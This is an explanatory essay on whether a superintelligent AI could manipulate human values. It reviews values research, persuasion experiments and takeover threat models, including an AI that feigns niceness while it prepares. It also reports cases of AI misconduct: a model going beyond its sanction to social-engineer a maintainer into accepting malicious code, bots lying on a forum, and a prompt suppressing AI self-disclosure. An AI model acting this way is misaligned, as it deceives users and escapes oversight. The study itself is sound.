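# How a Superintelligent System Could Manipulate Human Values

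## What values, manipulation and superintelligence mean here

Values are the broad goals and principles that people use across situations to rank other things, such as looking after one's family, obeying the law, getting rich or protecting nature. They usually change slowly, as people grow older, emigrate or train for a profession. A superintelligence would be an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including influencing people. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a system could change what most people value without their consent, and the question draws on psychology and philosophy as much as on computer science.

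In everyday speech, "changing someone's mind" can mean changing their opinion or changing what they care about. The dispute is hard to follow without separating the two, because an AI that changes what a person cares about has done something much bigger than one that talks them out of an opinion.

### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and values

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, uses the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A resident who opposes the development might believe that endangered species live there. A belief is an idea about what is true, and a survey of the site could prove this one wrong. The resident also has an unfavourable attitude to the project. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) defines attitudes as likes and dislikes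 towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. The resident has a preference among the options too, and would rather see the houses built on an old car park. A value, care for nature, underlies these, and the resident would also apply it to a vote on fishing quotas or a pesticide ban.

If someone convinces the resident that the land is degraded scrub, the resident's attitude may change in an afternoon while the value behind it stays the same. Two neighbours can also share an attitude but hold different values, one objecting for the sake of the birds and the other because new houses would change the character of the town. So an experiment that records a changed attitude has not shown a changed value, and most laboratory work on AI persuasion measures attitudes.

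Targeting people's values can also change their attitudes. Hanel and colleagues describe an experiment in which attacking the value of equality shifted opinions about affirmative action more than attacking affirmative action directly did, probably because people seldom have to defend their values and so have few defences ready.

Sharma and colleagues use the forest example to distinguish three ways an AI assistant could lead the resident astray. It could leave the resident with false beliefs about the land. It could pressure the resident, without the resident noticing, into believing that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express what the resident thinks. False beliefs and a bad draft leave the resident's priorities intact, and better information or a second draft would correct them. Pressure on the value judgment is closer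 to the manipulation of values, though a distorted judgment about one forest doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying value has changed.

### Schwartz's circle and how psychologists measure it

Much of the research on values uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates the theory's definition of basic values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". The original theory has ten basic values in four groups.

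| Group | Basic values | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and of nature; the welfare of those close by |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and stability; restraint and respect for rules; inherited customs |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Control over people and resources; success by social standards |
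| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Independent thought and action; novelty and excitement; pleasure |

Nearly everyone holds all ten values to some degree, but people differ in their value priorities, the order in which they rank them. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. The borders between values are drawn for convenience, like those between colours on a colour wheel. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues redrew them to give 19 narrower values, which they tested on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split universalism, for example, into tolerance, concern for justice and the protection of nature.

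The circle helps predict which other values will shift when one changes, which is useful to anyone trying to change values or notice the change. According to Hanel and colleagues, experiments that raised one value also raised its neighbours, lowered the values opposite and did not affect those at right angles. A campaign that made the resident more ambitious for wealth should therefore also make the resident care less about nature, even if it never mentioned the environment.

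Schwartz (2022), in a short introduction to the theory, adds two points that bear on manipulation. Values arouse emotion when they are activated. People are also rarely aware of their values when making everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when two values they cherish conflict.

Researchers commonly measure people's value priorities with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, three for each of the 19 values. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how well a chatbot can infer people's values, prints the full set, which includes "It is important to her to care for nature" and "It is important to her to have the power that money can bring". Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Most people finish in four to eight minutes. The method rests on the assumption,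 stated in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else.

Raw answers are misleading because some people rate everything highly. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from their score on each value. If the resident scores 5 on nature and 3 on wealth, with an average of 4 over the whole questionnaire, the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. A neighbour who scores 6 and 4, with an average of 5, gets the same adjusted scores and so has the same priorities.

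In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave the questionnaire to 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, which is respectable for a short questionnaire. But it could miss a change in what a value means to someone. Hanel and colleagues report that people in Brazil, India and Britain thought of quite different things when they considered equality, such as the fair treatment of children, equal pay or an end to racism. If an influence changed what "caring for nature" meant to the resident, so that a tidy golf course satisfied it, the resident's score might stay the same.

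People's reports of their own values can also shift towards what they have just read. In *AI and My Values*, 20 participants chatted with a bot over about a month. A language model then predicted their questionnaire answers and explained its reasoning. Nearly 64 per cent of the predictions fell within one point of the participant's own answer. Some participants then revised their view of themselves to fit the explanation. This is only weak evidence, because the participants were few and mostly young volunteers, but it is a concern for a field that learns about values by asking people.

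### Reading an effect size

Experiments on influence usually report their results as an effect size, written d. It is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

A d of about 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average member of the higher group scores higher than roughly 69 per cent of the other group.

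*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment with the PVQ-RR in which 200 American adults wrote advice on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. Before one of the dilemmas, three groups talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. The researchers then compared how much weight people gave to personal values (self-enhancement and openness to change) and to social ones (self-transcendence and conservation). The conversations shifted the balance towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the fixed text did. The standard deviation was about 0.84 points, so the effect size (d) was between 0.37 and 0.51.

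Ten minutes of even-handed chat had a medium effect, but the effect had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's long-term ranking of values, which shifts over years, from the priorities active during one judgment. The chat changed those active priorities rather than the long-term ranking. An effect size describes how much people changed, so finding out whether the change lasted takes a separate measurement.

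### Superintelligence, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so arguments about one have to extrapolate. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, offers a scale for persuasion, the ability that matters most here. The scale runs from the median human, through the working professional, to the best persuaders in history, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics. Superhuman persuasion means being meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. It does not require hypnosis or sentences that hijack the brain. Linch places the systems of mid-2026 within the human range. A full superintelligence would also outdo people at research, planning and nearly everything else, but some of the worries about values require only superhuman persuasion.

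Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing a person's mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word this way and excludes deception. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. Lying is the clearest case, but true statements can also be used to manipulate. If an assistant accurately told the resident about every job the development would create but never mentioned the forest, it would be giving reasons the resident could inspect while hiding how it selected them. Philosophers disagree about which of these cases count as manipulation. The meaning of "persuasion" also varies. Linch's use of the word includes lying, emotional pressure and flattery, so a forecast about persuasion in that sense is partly a forecast about manipulation.

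Coercion changes behaviour by force or threat. If the developer threatens to ruin the resident with lawsuits, the resident may stop objecting but still value the forest as much as before. Linch leaves out the crude version, in which a robot points a gun. A superintelligence that could coerce everyone might have little need to change anyone's values, which would be a different catastrophe from value manipulation.

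### Six routes into a person's values

Valuing draws on several ordinary capacities, and a person's values can be influenced through each of them. Attention determines which considerations, and so which values, are active when the resident weighs up the forest. Memory supplies the experiences, such as childhood walks there, from which the resident infers what matters. Group membership affects whose priorities the resident sees as "ours" and therefore as normal. Fear leads people to give more weight to self-protective values such as security and less to openness to change. Desire affects the feelings that make a goal attractive, so people can come to see something they repeatedly enjoy as worth pursuing for its own sake. People settle conflicts between their values by deliberating, and influencing that reasoning changes the conclusions they reach about their own priorities.

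Psychologists have their own list, which sorts value change by process. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) describes a framework by Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin with five processes: priming (activating an idea without the person's knowledge), adaptation to new circumstances, identification with others, the drive to stay consistent, and direct persuasion. The two lists overlap, since priming, for instance, works largely through attention. Steinert expects priming to produce only short-lived change. A long relationship with an AI companion could involve every item on both lists.

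### Why changed values are an unusual harm

Someone who loses money to fraud still sees it as a loss, so they can complain, and others can count the complaints. Changing a person's values removes that safeguard, because the person may no longer see a loss. If an AI led the resident to rank economic growth above nature, the resident could walk past the cleared site a year later and feel pleased. They would have objected under their earlier values, but by then anyone who asked them would hear only their new view.

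Some evidence suggests that approval is a poor test for harmful influence, even in milder cases. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, with complaints such as "it wasn't me". They could regret it because they still held their old values. Someone whose values had changed thoroughly would have no such complaint, so counts of regret will tend to miss the most extreme cases.

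A person's later approval of a value change does not show that the change was legitimate. Steinert cites research on police recruits, students and Poles who moved to Britain, all of whose values shifted to fit their new lives. Many of them would presumably endorse who they became, and few observers would say that anyone had wronged them. But victims of manipulation may also report that they are content, so the difference has to lie in how the change came about. A value change is legitimate in this sense if the process respects the person's own part in it, whatever values result.

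### Three views

The capability view is that a superintelligence could deliberately change most people's values. The resistance view is that human values are hard to change and that persuasion has firm limits, whoever or whatever attempts it. The side-effect view is that AI would change values as a by-product of optimisation and competition, even without a manipulator. The first two views contradict each other, but the side-effect view is compatible with either, because values that withstand a deliberate campaign might still drift over twenty years of living with AI systems designed to please people.

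## The case that a superintelligence could rewrite human values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic case for the capability view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), years before any chatbot was good enough to test it. One chapter describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of that chapter, lists them as amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wants.

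Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so the AI would have to outdo every advertiser, diplomat and preacher on Earth working together. Under Linch's weaker definition of superhuman persuasion, an AI only has to beat the best individuals. Bostrom suggests that an AI that lacked social skills at first could build them if it were good at AI research. In the book's takeover scenario, it then pretends to be nice while it prepares.

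In this scenario, the AI manipulates people because it needs something from them. Changing their values would be one of several ways to get it, and a useful one, since people who share the AI's goals don't need watching. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of two years of its own research, describes a small real case of an AI manipulating someone to get what it needed. While trying to solve a cyber security challenge, a model went beyond what the testers had sanctioned and used social engineering to try to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model needed only one approval, which didn't require changing the maintainer's values.

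The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the claim that greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Bostrom notes that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular power over nature. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom likens a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice, and Davis asks whether an elephant among mice might be a better comparison. A comment in the reading group's discussion suggests that humans may owe their power to passing on culture rather than to general intelligence. If that is right, a system much better than people at transmitting ideas would be powerful in the area that matters for values.

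Linch argued in December 2026 that AI persuasion is already within the human range, is reasonably likely to go well beyond it soon, and would be a key ability in many of the most probable routes to an AI takeover. Linch also argued that it could be catastrophic without a takeover, by entrenching preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. This last claim bears most directly on values, because a society could settle on the wrong goals and keep them without anyone seizing power.

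Linch now thinks that superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a 2023 forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would manage superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The order matters a good deal because people will have some time to study persuasion while AI is still weak in other areas if it comes first, but will face a persuader that is also better than they are at research and planning if it comes late.

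People who hold the capability view give four main arguments that a superintelligence could greatly change people's values. Neither Bostrom's list nor Linch's definition shows that anyone, however clever, could do this.

### Modelling a person

One argument treats a change of values as a search problem:

1. A superintelligence could model a person well enough to predict how they would respond to a message or an experience.
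2. It could try a great many approaches on the model and use only the most effective one on the person.
3. People's values depend on the messages and experiences they meet.
4. Therefore it could find a series of messages and experiences that would leave the person with whatever values it chose.

There is some evidence for the first premise. *AI and My Values* found that language models can predict people's answers to a values questionnaire fairly well, and AISI reports that they can infer hidden facts about people from conversation. But knowing what someone is like is easier than knowing what would change them, just as a doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure without knowing which drug will lower it.

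So far, knowing more about the listener has not made AI systems much more persuasive. Simon describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with language models. Models that put more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and demographics had very little effect. A defender of the argument can reply that these details give only a rough picture of a person. The defender may also be right that a system with years of someone's messages would do better, but this is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

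The argument also has a logical gap. Search finds the best option available, which may not be good enough. A chess engine in a lost position can examine millions of continuations, pick the best one and still lose. Similarly, if no series of conversations would make a devoted parent indifferent to their child, even a perfect model of the parent wouldn't help a superintelligence find one. The argument therefore needs the further premise that some workable method exists for nearly every person and every value.

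Learning from real people instead of a model would be slow, because a developer may wait years to find out whether a chat changed what someone cares about. A change in opinion, such as a person's view of a tax, can be measured within the hour.

### Prophets, cult leaders and dictators

It seems a superintelligence could profoundly change human values, because some people have done so and it could presumably do whatever they did. Linch names Muhammad as the peak of human ability in religious movements. Charles Manson led a small group of followers to murder, while Daryl Davis, a Black American musician, persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it.

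These cases show that adult values can change, but they are weaker evidence about most people. Manson used drugs and his power over followers as well as words. Religions have also grown through birth rates, conquest and the conversion of rulers, because adults who already have a creed are hard to convert. And the famous founders are a biased sample, since it leaves out the many would-be prophets whom nobody followed.

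Sceptics point out that dictators rose to power in wars and crises that they could not have produced on demand. An AI could wait for a crisis, though, or back many human proxies and concentrate on those who were making progress. This is a reasonable answer about gaining power but a weaker one about changing values, because people can obey a dictator and privately believe what they always did.

A more modest scenario needs only a slightly superhuman persuader. A likeable system might win over a few dozen talented people, or the head of an AI company, and they would then do things for it that it could not do alone. This is much easier to believe than the conversion of a whole population, because the AI would need deep influence over only a small group, some of whom might be inclined to trust it from the start. It could later use the power it gained through them on everybody else.

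One reason for doubt is that the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit, since skill at persuasion, unlike skill at advanced mathematics, has affected human reproduction for a very long time. Recent experiments are evidence against a strong form of this objection.

### Measured ability

The experimental argument is an extrapolation. Within a few years, AI systems have gone from matching ordinary people at persuasion to beating experts, and the trend shows no sign of stopping, so a superintelligence should be far more persuasive than any human.

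*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) traces the trend in AI persuasiveness. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as human writers, and a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. Laboratory tests may understate what a model can do. OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's arguments with posts from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o on the live forum, where its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, but the live test was closer to how a dishonest persuader would behave.

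The most demanding comparison with human experts is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

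The researchers sought strong opponents from three groups. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The third group was fundraising canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

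| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. The other leads use an average across experiments.)

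Debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could question it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. No individual debater, tournament winner or member of the public had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

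Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. Debaters had been writing about 54 words per message and taking 95 seconds over each, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect.

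The AI's advantage therefore came from the volume of claims it made. At human speed it was as persuasive as coached international debaters, but it showed no deeper insight into people than they did. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI persuades by modelling the individual. The results also blur the line between persuasion and manipulation, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants had almost no ability to tell when their partner was making things up. They could inspect the reasons in principle, but this was hard to do with 37 claims in 15 minutes.

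Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. On average, participants gave 7 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI. When participants received another pound about four and a half months later, neither effect showed up. Linch cautions that decisions about fractions of a pound may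 be a poor guide to ordinary giving.

Signing a petition is a more public act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments using eight real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with an AI, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a news report on AISI's review, reports a rise from about 21 per cent to about 40 per cent.

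The petition results are weaker evidence for the capability view than they first appear. The correlation between the conversations' effects on attitudes and on signatures was close to zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did, so the AI was largely mobilising sympathisers. A system that can do this to millions of people has real political power without giving anyone a new value.

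### Many people over many years

An AI could talk to millions of people at once, while a human canvasser talks to one at a time and stops at the end of the day. The AI could also write articles and make videos, and continue for decades. If each contact has even a small lasting effect, and the effects add up, the total could be large. This argument from scale does not require the AI to be especially brilliant in any one conversation.

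A superintelligence would already have a way to reach people, since hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. They may not always know they are talking to an AI. Faisal reports a test in which a single instruction cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI from close to 90 per cent to under 5 per cent. The cost of persuasion has fallen less than one might expect. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, once the cost of reaching people is included, against about $100 for traditional campaigning.

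The long-term effect of repeated conversations depends on whether their individual effects add up. If each conversation permanently added the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured months later, one conversation a month would move someone by almost 23 points in a year. If later conversations only restored the effect of the first, because the person had already heard the case, that person would never get much beyond the original 13 points and would slip back whenever the conversations stopped. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a priority for future research, so for now either outcome is possible.

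The argument also tends to assume a single persuader. If rival companies and governments have similar systems, much of their persuasion may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models would still have an advantage, since they could decide which positions their systems argue for. A superintelligence without an equal would be in a stronger position than any of these companies.

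### Changing values without taking over

An AI with unusual values might do better by advocating them openly than by trying to take over the world. A takeover attempt would probably fail, whereas human writers and influencers already shift people's values slightly. The AI could publish essays, start fashions or take its values for granted in conversations with billions of people. If it cares about the long-run future, a one per cent share of the world's values may be worth as much to it as a one per cent chance of controlling everything.

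The AI Bostrom describes hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. An AI that pursued partial influence, by contrast, would have reason to be visible, and might begin influencing people long before it could take over. Human values could then change a great deal while safety researchers were still watching for a takeover.

Plenty of evidence shows that values can drift like this. A person who grew up admiring glory might have prized humility if they had been born in another century. But differences between centuries come largely from upbringing, so they are better evidence that new generations can differ from old ones than that living adults can be converted. An AI promoting a bizarre value would also have to compete with people promoting attractive ones, such as family, freedom or status, and would normally lose. The method suits values close to popular ones, or tastes that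 require little sacrifice.

### From beating experts to changing any value

The experiments have shown that current systems beat experts at shifting opinions on ordinary policy questions in a single conversation, which is a much narrower claim than the capability view.

The AI was more persuasive than the expert debaters, but that doesn't show how far people's views can be moved. Its average effect was about 13 points on a 100-point scale, against 8 for the debaters, and both effects faded. Linch and Tadepalli both acknowledge that the signs of AI persuasion are weaker still outside the laboratory.

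The best-understood source of the AI's advantage in persuasion is the number of facts it can supply. These facts can change someone's view of a policy because they bear on things the person already cares about, as when the nature-loving resident learns that the forest is degraded scrub. The AI has no similar stock of facts to show that nature doesn't matter. Because this mechanism works through people's existing values, it leaves open whether values themselves change as opinions do. The debaters had also chosen positions they expected to argue well, and nobody has tested an AI on a goal with almost nothing to recommend it.

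A defender of the capability view can fairly reply that a superintelligence would not be limited to facts, text or a fifteen-minute conversation with a stranger. It could spend years as someone's friend, adviser and source of news. Existing experiments therefore cannot refute the view, but they cannot do much to establish it either, because they mostly did not measure the mechanisms a superintelligence would need. The evidence fits quite well with the weaker claim that an AI better than the best human persuaders could change a few people profoundly and many people's opinions temporarily. The stronger claim, that it could instill any value in most people, assumes that almost everyone could be led to adopt almost any value, and that an AI could do this before they or anyone around them objected.

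## The case that human values are hard to rewrite

People who hold the resistance view deny that an AI could lead almost anyone to adopt almost any value. They can sensibly concede that AI systems already out-argue expert debaters, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, and that people change over a lifetime. But they argue that the main obstacles to rewriting someone's values lie in that person's mind and daily life, so extra persuasive skill soon stops helping.

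Much of the evidence that human values are hard to rewrite comes from failed attempts to change them. When a failure came from the weaknesses of a human interrogator or canvasser, such as fatigue, it is poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence would not share those weaknesses. It is much better evidence if the attempt failed because human minds resist such change.

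### Why people check what they hear

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce an effect and do best by choosing whatever message produces it. If listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. People still listen to each other, so Sperber and colleagues conclude that the ability to communicate and the ability to check what others say must have evolved together. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because each stays mildly alert to the others.

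The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, calls this checking "open vigilance". In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, he argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. The vigilance is "open" because it also lets people accept surprising claims when they have good reasons. Mercier thinks it makes people largely immune to mass persuasion, which would explain why propaganda, advertising and political campaigns nearly always fail.

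Suppose a chatbot tells the resident who wants to save the forest that nature doesn't matter. The claim conflicts with most of what the resident believes about nature, and the chatbot has no record of being right about such things and no good argument. On Mercier's account, the resident will dismiss the claim however well the chatbot puts it.

Some psychologists have argued instead that people believe first and check later. Sperber and colleagues discuss an experiment by Daniel Gilbert in which participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father",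 the automatic belief disappeared.

Recent experiments with AI are harder for Mercier to explain. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it did. Still, later corrections reversed the effect, and the participants had no firm beliefs on the matter to check the AI's arguments against.

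People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them were talking to a language model, but some thought it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they assumed its opinions were fixed and saw little point in trying to change them.

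People are vigilant against deception, so a superintelligence would meet that vigilance in everyone it talked to. But vigilance has worked in the past partly because human liars contradict themselves, run out of details and get bad reputations, and some liars still succeed. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are far from gullible but doubts that deception is as rare and unsuccessful as Mercier thinks.

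Checking claims also doesn't necessarily protect a person's values. Someone who comes to care less about nature because they have new friends and pleasures unrelated to it hasn't accepted a false statement, so vigilance against false claims may not prevent the change.

### Prisoners, converts and voters

The fear of brainwashing dates from the early Cold War. The historian Rebecca Lemov, in an account published by Harvard (2025), describes how captured American airmen in the Korean War confessed to dropping germ weapons on China and Korea. Then 21 American prisoners announced that they would rather stay in China than go home. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, declared that their captors had converted them against their will. Around the same time, the agency began MKUltra, a secret research programme on mind control.

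But only 21 American prisoners stayed behind after the Korean War, while roughly 4,400 came home, and most of the 21 later left China too. The captors had controlled the prisoners' food, sleep, company and news, in some cases for years. They extracted false confessions this way but made few lasting converts.

Refusing to go home is an imperfect measure of conversion. A prisoner could have come to believe in communism and still gone home because he missed his family, and some of the 21 had reason to fear a court martial for collaborating.

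In the 1970s, worried parents accused the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, of brainwashing young people at residential workshops. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker reported what happened to about 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and no more than about one in twenty were full-time members two years later. These people had agreed to spend time with the church, so they should have been easier than average to convert.

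Introvigne writes in *Brainwashing* (2022) that most academics and courts have long rejected brainwashing theories. He has argued this side for decades, so Barker's counts are the better evidence.

Election campaigns allow a cleaner test, because researchers can choose at random whom a campaign contacts. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in a 2018 meta-analysis. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Contacting voters long before election day sometimes had an effect at first, but it faded before people voted.

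The evidence that people resist changes to their values is weaker than these averages suggest. A few dozen of the people Barker counted reorganised their lives around a new faith. Broockman and Kalla also found in 2016 that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Becoming less prejudiced is closer to a change of values than switching candidates would be.

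Human persuaders also get much less practice than a machine could. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* suggests that many strategies work only after long refinement for a particular kind of person. Humans never have enough data or time for this, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people.

This is a plausible explanation for the failure of canvassers, who get only a few minutes with each voter. It works less well for the prison camps, where the captors had plenty of time and could try again. Their failure looks more like a limit on how far human minds can be changed, although people who know they are being coerced have a reason to resist. They might resist less if they regarded the persuader as a friend.

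### How much people's values move over the years

Surveys that return to the same people show how much their views change in ordinary life. Answers vary from one interview to the next, and some of this is noise, such as a bad mood or a misread question. In 2020 the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey published a way of separating lasting change from noise using three interviews:

expected answer 3 = α + β × [φ × answer 2 + (1 − φ) × answer 1]

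Here α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two. If people change their minds and keep their new views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, and φ will be close to 1. If people have settled views and their answers vary around them, the two earlier answers should predict the third equally well, and φ will be about 0.5. Suppose the resident rates the importance of nature at 5 and then at 3. The next answer should be near 3 if the resident's view has changed lastingly, or near 4 if the resident has a settled view of 4.

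The General Social Survey interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey used answers to 183 of its questions to test whether people held settled views or changed them lastingly. For most questions, the answers fitted settled views better. The exceptions included questions about public behaviour and prominent issues such as same-sex marriage.

Most of those questions were about attitudes and habits, but studies using Schwartz's measures of values also find considerable stability. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young Italians for eight years from about the age of 20. In both studies, people who held a value more strongly than others at the start largely still did at the end. The Italian result is more striking because people's lives change so much in their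 twenties.

However, the correlation between the two surveys measures only whether people keep their positions relative to others. If everyone became one point keener on wealth, their relative positions would stay the same and the correlation would not fall. In Kiley and Vaisey's equation, the constant α would absorb the shift. A widely used AI that influenced everyone in the same direction could therefore change a society's values without making them look unstable by this measure. Researchers would also have to track the averages to detect such a change.

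The capability view can also explain the stability found in these surveys. The people surveyed mostly kept the same jobs, homes and friends, and nobody was making a sustained effort to change their values. The values of the police recruits and migrants Steinert describes did change, because their circumstances changed. A canvasser can't change someone's circumstances that much, but a superintelligence with enough influence over a person's work and relationships might be able to. However, the tendency of values to drift back after a brief influence ends does seem to be a feature of human minds.

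### From the laboratory to daily life

If AI is as persuasive as the experiments indicate, there should be signs of it elsewhere by now. Tadepalli looked for them in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very few. Some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. In one, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

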